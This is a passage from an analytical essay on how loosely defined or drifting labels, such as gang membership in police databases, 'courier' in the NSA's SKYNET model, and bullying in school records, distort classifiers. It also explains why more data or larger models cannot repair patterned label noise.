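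A second case concerns more than 100 Venezuelans whom the government flew to a prison in El Salvador on 15 March 2025. A federal judge ordered the planes back, but officials handed the men over anyway. The judge later ruled the removals unlawful. Law360's *DC Circ. Judges Clash Over Fate Of Deported Venezuelans* describes a hearing on 25 September 2026, at which the government tried to overturn an order to facilitate the men's return. Four days later, all 11 active judges of the appeals court in Washington heard argument on whether the lower court may continue its inquiry into who defied the order to return the planes. Ansari and Meraji (2026) wrote *Will Trump Administration Officials Be Held Accountable for Defying a Court Order?* for the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents the men. Both matters were still pending at the end of September.

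These disputes are about presidential power, fair notice and obedience to a court. None of the rulings decided whether 8 points is good evidence of membership. A habeas hearing could at least decide this for one person, because the government would have to defend its evidence and Luis could reply that the men in the photo were his teammates.

### Gang databases in California and Chicago

American police forces have kept lists of gang members for decades. CalGang, a database shared by police agencies across California, listed more than 150,000 people in 2015. To be added, a person generally had to meet two criteria from a set that included admitting membership, having gang tattoos, wearing gang dress, visiting gang areas and associating with documented gang members. A teenager who often visited a listed cousin in a gang area could therefore meet two criteria without committing a crime.

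In *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System*, the California State Auditor (2016) checked four agencies' entries for 100 people. The agencies had too little support to include 13 of them at all. Of the 563 criteria that officers had recorded for the 100 people, 131 (23%) lacked adequate support. The database also listed 42 people as less than a year old when officers added them, 28 of them for admitting that they were gang members. Those birth dates must be wrong, and they show careless record-keeping more than any bias towards association.

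The auditor's staff checked only whether an agency's files supported each criterion, not whether the person was in a gang. The teenager's entry would have passed if a file fully documented his visits to his cousin.

In Chicago, police marked people as gang members on "gang arrest cards". In its *Review of the Chicago Police Department's "Gang Database"*, the city's Office of Inspector General (2019) counted 134,242 people on these cards, about 95% of them Black or Latino. Officers had recorded no reason for designating more than 15,000 of these people. Those entries can't support a claim of drift, because nobody can now tell whether the officer had seen a crime or only contact with gang members. The missing reasons are also a serious fault because people can't dispute evidence that officers didn't record.

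California put its Department of Justice in charge of the CalGang database in 2017, and by 2020 the number of people in it had fallen to about 78,000. The fall shows that a list can shrink when someone outside the police can force a review. It doesn't prove that officers had adopted a stricter idea of membership, because much of it may be due to agencies removing old or unsupported entries.

### SKYNET and the journalist

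The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to find al-Qaeda's couriers from phone records in a project called SKYNET. Edward Snowden leaked slides about it, which The Intercept published in 2015. Analysts had records of about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan, including whom people called, where they travelled and how often they swapped SIM cards. Their only positive examples were seven known couriers. They trained a model on six of them and tested whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 other phone users.

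At a cut-off that would miss half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of other people, and a later version wrongly flagged 0.008%. Among 55 million phones, those rates come to 99,000 and 4,400 people.

Ahmad Zaidan, who ran Al Jazeera's office in Islamabad, received one of the highest scores. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and a journalist on that beat has to call militants and travel to meet them, much as a courier does. Nobody had redefined "courier" to include reporters. His contact with militants affected his score through the characteristics that the model used. A note on the same slide listed Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda, which looks more like a problem with the definition. He denied being a member, and the slide gives no reason for the entry.

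In 2016 Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes. The statistician Patrick Ball told the site that the analysts had far too few known couriers to train or test such a model properly. Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that nothing in the slides showed anyone choosing drone targets from the scores, and that the project looked more like a way to find leads. Robbins was right that the slides don't support the claim about deaths. Ball's criticism holds however the scores were used, because a test with one held-back courier can't show much about how many others the model would miss.

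### Why a definition might drift

One proposed cause is a shortage of confirmed cases. B. said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked Hamas's junior operatives before the war, so the army didn't know who they were. A team that needs thousands of positive examples and has few may be tempted to add people who are nearly in the category, such as ministry employees. This is plausible, but SKYNET's analysts had only seven examples and did not add associates or relatives to get more. The shortage also can't explain the validation guide, which is a checklist and needed no training examples.

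An agency that intercepts phone traffic gets contact data for almost everyone with little extra effort, while evidence that a man planned an attack takes weeks of work to gather and may not exist. This difference explains fairly well why contacts dominate the characteristics that a model uses. It explains labels less well, because an agency can collect everyone's calls and still require better evidence before it calls a person a member.

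Demand for names probably matters more, at least in war. B. said that his superiors shouted "Bring us more targets", and that officers responded by lowering the threshold. His is the only direct testimony linking pressure to a change in who counted, and he had reasons to stress the pressure, since it shifts some of the blame to his superiors. Police may face similar pressure if supervisors judge officers by how many gang members they record. In 2020 California's attorney general cut off access to CalGang entries made by the Los Angeles police after an investigation into officers suspected of falsely recording people as gang members.

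The last proposed cause is the wording of the criteria. Seven of the validation guide's 20 items refer to "known" members, and the form doesn't define the term. Suppose two of Luis's teammates have convictions for gang activity, and an officer validates Luis because of his texts and the team photo. If Luis now counts as a known member, his friend Marco can reach 8 points by texting Luis and appearing in a birthday photo with Luis and one of the teammates. Marco's workmate, who has never met either of the convicted men, can then do the same by texting Marco and appearing in a photo with Marco and Luis.

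In this chain the written definition never changes, but each step brings in people further removed from any crime. CalGang's criterion about associating with documented gang members has the same weakness. Nobody has published evidence of how often such chains occur or how long they get, so this design fault is not a proven cause of error. A simple fix would be to count only people with a conviction or a clear admission as "known", which would stop the chain at Luis.

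### The case for using contacts

The best defence of association evidence is that clandestine groups leave little other evidence of membership. Tren de Aragua publishes no list of members, and the IDF says that Hamas tries to conceal its tens of thousands of militants among civilians. An investigator who ignored contacts would miss most of the people she was looking for, including organisers who never touch a weapon. Association also sometimes makes someone a member, since a man who takes orders from a commander belongs to the group before he carries any out.

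Networks help predict violence. In *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence in Chicago*, Green, Horel and Papachristos (2017) studied 138,163 people linked by joint arrests. They estimated that 63% of 11,123 shootings spread along these links like an infection, with an average of 125 days between one victim and the next. A city could use these links to offer protection to a victim's associates.

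The finding supports using contact to predict shootings, but not to define who is violent. The researchers could show that links predict shootings only because they recorded the two separately. If they had counted everyone with a link to a victim as violent, the prediction would have been correct by definition and therefore useless. They also predicted who would be shot, and a risk of being shot is a reason to warn or protect someone. The links they used were joint arrests, which are closer ties than appearing in a photo.

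Contact with a known gang member may be very useful for finding other members but still be poor evidence that someone belongs. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 men, 100 are in a gang, and 95 of them exchange messages with a known member. So do 5% of the other 9,900 men (495), because they are cousins, neighbours or customers. An investigator who starts with the messages cuts her list from 10,000 names to 590 and loses only five members, but just 16% of the men on the list are in the gang.

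A second fact, such as a group photo, helps less than one might expect, because a cousin who texts a gang member is also likely to be at the same weddings. Suppose 60 of the 95 members also appear in a photo with known members. If photos were unrelated to messages and only 5% of the 495 other men appeared in one, the list would hold 60 members and 25 others, making it 71% members. If 40% of the 495 appeared in one, the list would hold 60 members and 198 others, and only 23% would be members. The validation guide adds the points for messages and photos as though they were independent evidence, when both may come from a single friendship.

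A defender can fairly reply that officers know more than the form asks for, and that a supervisor would notice if a contact took place at a family wedding. This is a good reason to use the score to decide whom to interview, but a weaker reason to trust the final decisions, because no one has checked them.

### An independent check

To find out whether "member" has come to mean "in contact with members", an outside body would need a random sample of people from the list, taken from several years, and some people with similar contacts whom officials never listed. It should first write down what membership means. If police and youth workers can't agree on that, it should report results under both definitions.

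Reviewers would then judge each case without seeing the contact evidence or knowing whether the person was on the list. They would need facts that the original officers didn't rely on, such as later convictions, testimony from former members, or staff records that an army seized from the group. Many cases would stay unresolved, and the reviewers should report these separately instead of counting them as innocent.

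Suppose the reviewers confirm as members 80% of the people whom officers listed for something they did, but only 20% of those listed for their contacts. Contact would then be a poor stand-in for membership. If the second group also grew from a tenth to half of new entries over five years, under the same written rule, the definition would have drifted towards contact. If the reviewers confirmed both groups at about the same rate, the defenders would be right, and contacts would help identify members as officials say they do.

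For Lavender, a quicker test would be to compare dated copies of the training labels and count the civil defence workers in each, but only the Israeli military could supply the copies. The American check should be easier to start because the Department of Justice's memo requires the Department of Homeland Security to keep every completed validation form. An inspector or a judge with access could count the people who reached 8 points only through messages, photos and shared addresses.

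## Do the categories themselves widen over time?

Officials can widen the category "gang member" by rewriting a checklist. Ordinary words for harm can also widen without a formal change, as people gradually apply them to more things. When developers use such a word as a label, cases marked ten years apart may have been labeled under different rules, even though the dataset column has the same name.

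Suppose the school with one tutor has kept its old incident reports. Staff marked 40 of 200 reports as bullying in 2006 and 90 of 200 in 2026. Any of three changes could explain the rise:

- The word's meaning has widened. Staff now count leaving a girl out of a group chat as bullying, and would say so if asked.
- Staff have lowered their threshold. They would give the same definition as in 2006, but they mark a shove that their predecessors would have let pass.
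- The world has changed under a fixed rule. Pupils really do bully each other more.

Machine-learning researchers use the term concept drift for a change over time in Pr(y = 1 | x), the chance that a case with attributes x is positive. Their standard examples are of the third kind. Spammers learn to avoid the word "lottery", so it stops being a good sign of spam, although everyone still agrees on what spam is. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data. If the labellers' standard has changed instead, retraining will teach the model the new standard, so someone first has to decide whether it is better than the old one.

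The school could find out which change happened by having today's staff mark the 2006 reports again, with the dates hidden. If they mark 40 as bullying, the standard hasn't changed and the rise comes from the pupils. If they mark 70, the change in standard accounts for about 30 of the extra 50 cases. Reading those 30 would show whether they are new kinds of incident or milder ones. The test probably understates how much the standard has changed, because staff in 2006 may not have written up incidents that nobody then considered bullying.

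### Concept creep and the case of bullying

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. His original cases were abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) distinguishes horizontal creep, in which people apply a concept to new kinds of case, from vertical creep, in which they apply it to milder ones. Psychologists in the 1970s used "bullying" for a fairly specific kind of aggression among children, and the word has since spread in both directions.

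| Bullying in the 1970s | What the word now also covers | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Among children | Adults at work | Horizontal |
| Intimidation | Shunning and exclusion | Horizontal |
| In person | Online | Horizontal |
| Intentional | Unintentional | Vertical |
| Repeated | A single act | Vertical |
| By someone with more power | By an equal or someone with less power | Vertical |

The two directions aren't always easy to separate. An unintentional slight, for example, could be a milder form of bullying or a different kind of behaviour. The table still shows labellers how much the meaning of one word can change. A boy who once unintentionally upset a friend online would have passed only the first test in the 1970s, but he might be a positive example now.

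Haslam suggested that people have become more sensitive to harm, and that severe harm has become rarer, so the existing terms can be applied to lesser harms. He expected this widening to have both good and bad effects. Calling neglect a form of abuse can get help to children who weren't receiving any, but a very broad concept may make serious cases seem trivial.

The best evidence on whether written rules widen comes from psychiatry. Haslam and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders, published from 1980 to 2013. It found no general loosening of the criteria, although those for some conditions, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had clearly widened. So people can widely believe that a whole group of categories has widened when most of them have not.

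### Measuring creep in text

Most research on concept creep uses large collections of dated text. In about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, researchers found that "bullying", "trauma", "addiction", "harassment" and "prejudice" became more common, and that some of these words appeared in a wider range of contexts. "Addiction", for instance, came to be used less about substances and more about behaviour such as gaming.

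To look for vertical creep, Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, measured the emotional severity of the words that appear near a term. They took every word within five words of "anxiety" or "depression" and looked it up in a list of nearly 14,000 words that Americans had rated from 1 to 9 for pleasantness and for arousal. Each neighbouring word then got the score

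severity = (10 − pleasantness) + arousal

which runs from 2 for pleasant, calm words to 18 for unpleasant, intense ones. The average neighbour scored 7.9, and "disorder" scored 10.1. If people now use "anxiety" for everyday worries, the yearly average should have fallen between 1970 and 2018. An earlier study had found such a fall for "trauma".

Average severity rose for both "anxiety" and "depression", in psychology abstracts and in a general collection of American books, magazines, newspapers and broadcasts. The trend was strongest for "anxiety" in the abstracts, where the year accounted for 73% of the variation in severity, and weakest for "anxiety" in the general texts, at 13%. Much of the rise came from clinical words. "Disorder" and "symptom" became more common near "anxiety" in the abstracts, and "anxiety" and "depression" increasingly appeared together.

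This result goes against the prediction, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. They add that vertical creep may have happened anyway, since people might describe milder distress in more clinical language. For example, a student who writes that exam nerves are "a symptom of my anxiety disorder" raises the severity score while applying the word to a mild case. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it also weakens the supporting result for "trauma", because the same method produced both results and neighbouring words are only indirect evidence of which cases people would put in a category.

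### The Harm Concept Breadth Scale

A more direct method is to describe cases and ask people whether the word applies. McGrath and Haslam (2020) did this in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*. They wrote 66 short stories about possible instances of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma, tested them on 350 Americans, and kept the ten that worked best for each concept. In one, Arlene's colleagues sometimes play pranks on her even after she has asked them to stop. In another, fifteen-year-old Danny has moved to a new state with his family and finds it hard to make friends. Participants rate how much they agree that the first is bullying and the second is trauma, on a scale from 1 to 6. A higher average means broader concepts.

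People who defined one concept broadly tended to define the others broadly too, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.47 between the four parts of the scale. Broader concepts had weak to moderate associations with liberal politics, empathy and being female. McGrath and Haslam also expected older people to have narrower concepts because they had learned the words earlier. Haslam and colleagues later reported no link with age. This fits poorly with the idea that each generation brings in wider meanings, though older people may have updated their concepts.

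One round of answers shows how people differ, but not whether answers change over time. Because the 40 stories are fixed, researchers could give them to comparable samples every few years and see whether the averages rise. A labelling team could do the same with 40 of its own borderline cases.

### Dots, faces and research proposals

Concepts can also widen within an hour. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue, and half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end. For some students this share then fell in steps to 6%, while for the rest it stayed at half. Students in the stable group judged the same colours the same way throughout. Those who saw fewer blue dots began to call some dots blue that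 they would earlier have called purple.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with computer-generated faces and short research proposals. Students judged whether each face was a threat, and approved or rejected each proposal as if they sat on an ethics board. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieves itching when it actually causes itching, and record their reaction. As threatening faces and unethical proposals became rare, students judged more neutral faces to be threats and rejected more of the ambiguous proposals.

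| Question | Students | Judgements each | Share from the blue, threatening or unethical end | Coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 21 | 1,000 | 50%, falling to 6% | 12.5 (8.9 to 16.1) |
| Is this person a threat? | 48 | 800 | 50%, falling to 6% | 4.8 (3.1 to 6.5) |
| Should this study go ahead? | 84 | 240 | 33%, falling to 4% | 5.1 (3.1 to 7.1) |

The coefficient comes from a statistical model and reflects how differently the two groups' judgements changed over time, adjusted for where each item lay on its scale. None of the intervals includes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The coefficients can't be converted into a percentage of cases, and they can't be compared across rows because the scales differ. Levari and colleagues show the size of the shift only as curves, which separate mainly in the middle of the range, where the ambiguous items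 are.

In further versions of the dot experiment, the effect appeared even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, made the drop sudden, or asked students to stay consistent. Adding a $10 prize for the five most consistent students seems to have weakened the effect without removing it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer dots blue.

This is the closest of the three changes at the school to a lower threshold. Nobody had given the students a reason to think differently about blue or research ethics, and the reversal suggests that their standard depended on what else they had been looking at. It is unknown whether such shifts last for years, as concept creep does.

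### When rarity has the opposite effect

Research on baggage screening and radiology had long found the opposite effect. People searching for something rare tend to miss it because they get used to saying no. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, review both effects and conclude that which one appears depends largely on feedback. People become more reluctant to say yes if they learn after each answer whether they were right, or if they know how rare the target is. Levari's students got no feedback, and even those the researchers warned knew only that blue dots would become less common.

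According to Lyu and colleagues, people who get no feedback reliably widen their categories for colours and other judgements that have no clear standard, but do so less consistently for other judgements. Of three studies in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, one found a shift towards saying yes, one a small shift and one none. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, novices and medical experts looked for blast cells, a sign of blood cancers such as leukaemia. When the cells were rare, both groups became more cautious about identifying a cell as a blast if they had feedback, and changed little or not at all without it. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found a widening without feedback that was too small to distinguish from chance.

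Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question whether the effect is universal. They cite work in which judgements of women's body size shifted but judgements of men's did not, which suggests that social expectations matter as well as frequency. They also cite a later study by Levari, in which the effect shrank or vanished when the rare category came to include more extreme examples. An occasional very severe case may therefore help keep a judge's standard from shifting.

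### What this means for people who label

Suppose a website's filter removes death threats automatically, so its content moderators see mostly rudeness. If they behave like Levari's students, they will start to mark mild rudeness as abuse, and a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same. If they behave like baggage screeners, they will miss the few threats that get through. Few researchers seem to have tested this on people labelling contested categories.

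The best field experiment concerns a category with a right answer. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 users of a medical labelling app look for blast cells, which made up 20% of the unlabelled images. The app mixed in feedback images, for which it gave the correct answer. When blast cells also made up 20% of the feedback images, people giving yes-or-no answers missed more than a third of the blast cells in the unlabelled images. Raising that share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. With the 20% feedback, the pooled answers of nine people still missed 28% of blast cells, and models trained on the pooled labels missed 24%.

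A moderation team could copy the method, but a senior moderator's opinions would serve as the "correct answers", so feedback would only hold everyone to that person's standard.

Smaller studies show other ways labels can shift. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, had two people mark which examples were annoying. One of them marked 5.6% of recent examples in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day, with no trend within either batch. The researchers could check this because they had kept the batches separate and hidden some repeated items among the new ones. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next text seemed less subjective than it otherwise would have. This is the kind of contrast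 Levari and colleagues describe, though it is one person's impression.

The annotation form can affect labels as much as the cases do. In an experiment described in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when a question about offensive language came before it. A team that reordered its form between two rounds could easily mistake that difference for a change in the concept or in the tweets. Tiredness may also change how annotators label. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identified 18 annotators of ordinary photographs whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points within a session, although the meanings of categories such as "cat" and "truck" presumably had not changed.

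Merging old and new labels can also mislead the model. Suppose a company combines comments from 2016, when its annotators ignored exclusion, with comments from 2026, when they marked it as bullying. The remark "nobody invite Sam" would then be labelled as bullying if it came from 2026 but not if it came from 2016. The model can fit both labels by relying on features typical of recent comments, such as the name of a new app, because these will occur more often with the bullying label. It may then treat harmless mentions of the app as a sign of bullying. If the company records the date and guideline version beside each label, it can easily check for this problem and then have current annotators re-mark a sample of the old comments.

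Revising guidelines after labelling begins is often sensible, because annotators find unforeseen cases. For *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (2023), two researchers and a lexicographer noticed that some tweets were provocative although Twitter's rules would class them as neutral. They refined their guidelines until their agreement reached 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and only then hired a company to label the whole dataset. Finishing the revisions on a trial set is safer than changing the rule halfway through the main dataset, when the early labels would have to be redone.

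### Language models as judges

There are also few tests on language models, and they don't show a simple version of the human effect. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small models long lists of sentences and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. The detailed results for one of them, Llama 3, show that it caught a smaller share of the harmful sentences when they made up 5% of the list than when they made up half. This is closer to the result for baggage screeners than to the result for Levari's students. But the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are well behind current ones. They also saw all the sentences at once, whereas a moderator sees a gradual change.

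Albrecht and Spektor trained a much simpler neural network on a sequence where one of two categories became rare. The network then recognised every member of the common category but only 61% of the rare one. They point out that models built to minimise errors generally favour the common category, since guessing it is usually right.

Changing the model that applies a label may affect how often the label is assigned more than changing the guidelines does. For *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on historical Polish, researchers asked five large language models which of 301 machine-written passages were prejudiced, and amended the written criterion between two runs. The rate at which each model labelled passages prejudiced changed by at most 1.7 percentage points between runs, but in the second run the rates ranged from 6.3% to 39.9% across models. The amendment concerned only when to answer "unclear",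 so a bigger revision might well have moved the rates further. Still, replacing the judging model partway through a project could make a category appear to grow sixfold.

A company that keeps an old version of its model can check whether a category has widened by running the old version on new cases and the new version on old ones. This is the school's re-marking test without the staff time. But models may ignore a revised standard, which could undermine the check. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most LLM safety judges kept most of their verdicts when researchers gave them new context.

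### Inflation or correction

A wider category may also be a better one. If "bullying" covers only children, a nurse whose manager humiliates her every day is a negative example, and many people would say the old definition was wrong to exclude her. Critics reply that the same widening lets in trivial cases. Kitsik (2025) examines this dispute in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*. She defines the inflation of a problem concept as a change in usage that makes it easier to use a term to point to a problem of some kind, and leaves open whether the change is good. Such inflation comes from the political right as well as the left, and conservatives have helped to widen "censorship" and "cancelling".

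Some critics of inflation argue that broad words blur important differences, so people can no longer say clearly what happened. Supporters answer that broad words reveal similarities, for example between harassment at work and in the street. Kitsik thinks both sides exaggerate the power of vocabulary. Spanish speakers use *dedos* for both fingers and toes without confusing them, and English speakers who need to distinguish a single insult from a year of threats can add a few words.

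She is probably right about conversation, but a yes-or-no label can't include the few extra words. The single "unsafe" label for chatbot replies had the same problem. The critics' complaint is therefore stronger for training data than for speech. Developers can address it by recording the kind and severity of each case separately, which also lets later users apply a narrower definition.

Kitsik argues that the real stake is attention, meaning the time, money and effort a community gives to a problem. Terms such as "sexual harassment" direct attention partly by provoking emotion and partly through existing commitments. A university that has promised to act on sexual harassment has to act on whatever people come to accept as sexual harassment. Labels can have the same effect more mechanically. If a school's software alerts the head to every case of bullying, and staff start to count exclusion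 from group chats as bullying, the head gets more alerts even though nobody decided she should.

The most useful evidence for telling a correction from an inflation would be whether the new cases involve the harm that made people care about the old ones. Haslam defended extending "addiction" to some compulsive behaviour partly because it resembles substance addiction in its biology and its response to treatment. The school could follow pupils for a term after each incident. Suppose 30% of pupils bullied in the 1970s sense miss ten or more days, compared with 10% of similar pupils who had no incident. If the figure for pupils left out of group chats is 28%, the old definition was missing serious cases. If it is 11%, staff have probably added cases that do little harm of this kind.

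The school should also check whether severe cases now wait longer for help, since critics fear that attention will move away from them. Kitsik cites an experiment that supports a related worry. People who had seen marginal examples of a concept judged the harm to be less serious than people who had seen typical examples did.

Staff could also test why the category widened by marking the group-chat cases again in a set that includes many violent assaults. If they no longer call the group-chat cases bullying, their earlier judgement probably depended on how rare serious incidents had become at the school. If they still do, and can explain why, they are more likely to have changed their minds for a reason. But even a shift caused by rarity can be justified. Kitsik suggests that a community which has dealt with the worst forms of a problem may reasonably turn to subtler ones.

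The follow-up figures could also fall in between. If 18% of the excluded pupils miss ten or more days, the head of mathematics and the counsellor may still disagree about whether exclusion should count as "bullying".

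## Can more data or a better model repair a wrong label?

When people doubt a label, developers often offer to collect more records or train a larger model. This can help if the sample was small or the model was too simple, but it would not settle whether leaving a pupil out of a group chat is bullying. The classifier learns from whatever the school's staff marked, including marks that the counsellor or the head of mathematics thinks are wrong.

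### What a model learns from unlimited data

Among people with the same recorded attributes x, let p be the share marked 1. If a model gives them all the score q, the slope of the loss used earlier for soft labels is (q − p) / (q × (1 − q)), which doesn't include the truth, y. The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so training pushes q towards p. In a small sample, p is a rough estimate, but as the data grow, it settles at Pr(s = 1 | x), the chance that a person with those attributes is marked 1.

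In a hypothetical city of 100,000 people, 1,000 are gang members and 4,000 are associates, such as cousins, neighbours and youth workers, whose phone records look just like the members'. The other 95,000 have quite different records. A model scores each person using only phone records, and the police flag anyone who scores above 0.5.

| | Officers mark only members | Officers also mark half the associates |
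|---|---|---|
| People with the members' phone profile | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Of these, marked 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Score for the profile | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| People flagged | 0 | 5,000 |
| Members among those flagged | none | 1,000 (20%) |

With correct labels, the model gives each of the 5,000 people a score of 0.2 and flags nobody. That score is right because phone records can't separate members from associates in this city. With the loose labels, the model flags all 5,000. It repeats the officers' error on the 2,000 people they had wrongly marked and adds the 2,000 associates they had left alone.

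More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.6 more precise. A sample of 500 people with this profile would give a margin of error of about four percentage points, and 50,000 such people from similar cities would reduce it to less than half a point.

A better model could help a little. Suppose the officers marked associates who appeared in a photo with a member, every member also appears in such a photo, and a new model can use photos as well as phone records. The model would score the 3,000 marked people 1.0 and everyone else 0. Precision would rise from 20% to 33%. A model that reproduces these marks perfectly can't do better than that, because only a third of the marked people are members.

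The cut-off matters here because if the police had taken the 5,000 highest scores, both sets of labels would have given them the same list. But loose labels can also produce the wrong ranking. Suppose another 500 people share a different profile, 200 of them are members, and officers mark only those 200. This group scores 0.4 and should rank above people with the phone profile, whose correct score is 0.2, but the loose labels raise the phone profile's score to 0.6 and rank it higher.

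### Testing against the same labels

An analyst normally tests the model on people held back from training. If officers labeled those people by the same loose rule, the results look good.

| | Precision against the officers' marks | Real precision |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records only | 60% | 20% |
| Phone records and photos | 100% | 33% |

This is circular validation, in which the test repeats the error it should detect. Other common checks fail in the same way. The phone model's scores look well calibrated because officers marked 60% of the people who score 0.6, and the model agrees with the officers' marks 98% of the time overall. The reported check of Lavender's accuracy would have had the same flaw if staff counted anyone affiliated with Hamas as a correct result.

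A small independent test is more useful than a large circular one. If reviewers who know what counts as membership examined 100 of the 5,000 flagged people, they would find about 20 members. Chance would rarely take that number outside 12 to 28, so the sample would be enough to rule out a membership rate of 60% among the people flagged.

Faulty test labels can also make a good model look bad. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested systems on choosing which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. It scored each system's unchanged answers to 4,861 items against successively corrected labels. The last correction alone raised language models' scores by 1.7 to 3.8 points, but raised the scores of systems trained specifically for the task by less than one point. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) checked two datasets of sentences translated into formal logic and found errors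 in about 42% of the items. Leading language models scored 11 to 23 points higher on the corrected versions. In both cases, though, experts could largely agree on the right answer.

### Random errors and patterned errors

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, give a formula for how labelling errors change what a model learns. In the notation used here, it is

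Pr(s = 1 | x) = (1 − a) × Pr(y = 1 | x) + b × Pr(y = 0 | x)

where a is the chance that labellers give a real positive a 0, and b is the chance that they give a real negative a 1. For the phone profile, a is 0 and b is 0.5, so the score is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Researchers distinguish types of label noise by what a and b depend on.

| Type of noise | What the chance of error depends on | Example |
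|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | A clerk mistypes one label in ten |
| Class-conditional | Only the true class | Officers miss 40% of members, whoever they are |
| Feature-dependent | The person's attributes, and often the true class too | Officers mark associates who text members |

Random noise is the easiest to deal with. If a clerk mistypes a random tenth of the labels, a true probability of 0.2 becomes 0.26 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.74, but 0.5 stays at 0.5. Everyone therefore stays on the same side of a 0.5 cut-off, and with enough data the model makes the same decisions as it would with clean labels.

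Class-conditional noise can shift people across the cut-off. If officers miss 40% of members, every probability shrinks to 0.6 of its true value, and the police should lower the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3. To do that, they need to know the error rate, which they could estimate by checking how many people who are certainly members the officers had marked. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) concludes that without any such knowledge, the best classifier may be impossible to learn, even when the errors have nothing to do with people's attributes.

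Loose definitions produce feature-dependent noise, and the invented city shows why this noise is so hard to correct. A different city with 3,000 real members and no labelling errors would produce exactly the same phone records and marks. No algorithm can determine from the file which city it came from, so somebody has to supply information from outside the file.

Im and Grigas prove a general version of this. They compare a model trained on noisy labels with one trained on clean labels, and show that with high probability the noisy one's extra error is at most

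3Cρ + 2G(n)

Here ρ is an upper limit on a + b, C is the most that changing a label can change the loss, and G(n) shrinks towards zero as the number of cases, n, grows. More data removes G(n) but leaves 3Cρ. The limit is loose, since 3Cρ is 1.5 for the invented city and an error rate can't exceed 1. But they also prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid a penalty proportional to the average noise. Avoiding that penalty takes clean examples or strong assumptions.

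Some feature-dependent noise is harmless. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that the best yes-or-no decisions can stay the same if the chance of error depends on a person's attributes but not on the true class. In the city, officers would have to mislabel members and associates equally often among people with the phone profile. If they were wrong less than half the time, the score would stay below 0.5. The paper also describes a wide range of noise that leaves the ranking intact. Gang lists are unlikely to meet the equal-error condition, because officers who count contacts add associates without dropping members.

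Several labels for each person can also help. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) shows that one noisy label per case generally isn't enough to recover the true label, but several can be. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes using three or more imperfect labels, perhaps from different language models, to correct a statistical analysis. It warns that labelling errors can bias conclusions even when more than 90% of the labels are right. But three officers who follow the same checklist would mark the same associates, so comparing their labels wouldn't reveal errors in the checklist.

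### When extra information makes a model worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel's *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* shows that adding information can make a model worse when the label is biased, even though a model can ignore what it doesn't need. The paper's main example is the defendant's neighbourhood, and some invented numbers illustrate how this works.

Suppose Adam and Bill each have three past arrests. In Adam's heavily policed neighbourhood, police make an arrest for half of all offences, so he has probably committed about six. In Bill's, they make an arrest for a tenth, so he has probably committed about thirty. Both then offend less often, and over the next two years Adam commits four offences and Bill ten. Adam can expect two arrests and Bill one. A model given only their arrest records ranks them equally. If it is also given their neighbourhoods, it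 correctly predicts more arrests for Adam and therefore ranks him as the greater danger, even though he commits fewer offences.

In general, leaving out the extra attribute brings predictions closer to the truth on average if, among people who are alike on all the other attributes, it rises with the label but falls with the truth, or the reverse. The researchers prove this for models in which the extra attribute has a linear effect. They also prove that extra information generally helps when the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise.

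An analyst can easily check how an attribute relates to the label, but usually can't check how it relates to the truth. The researchers had real rearrest records for 25,918 felony cases but had to simulate whether people reoffended. Leaving out location helped when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but hurt when they assumed those people were considerably more likely to. The arrest data can't show which assumption is right.

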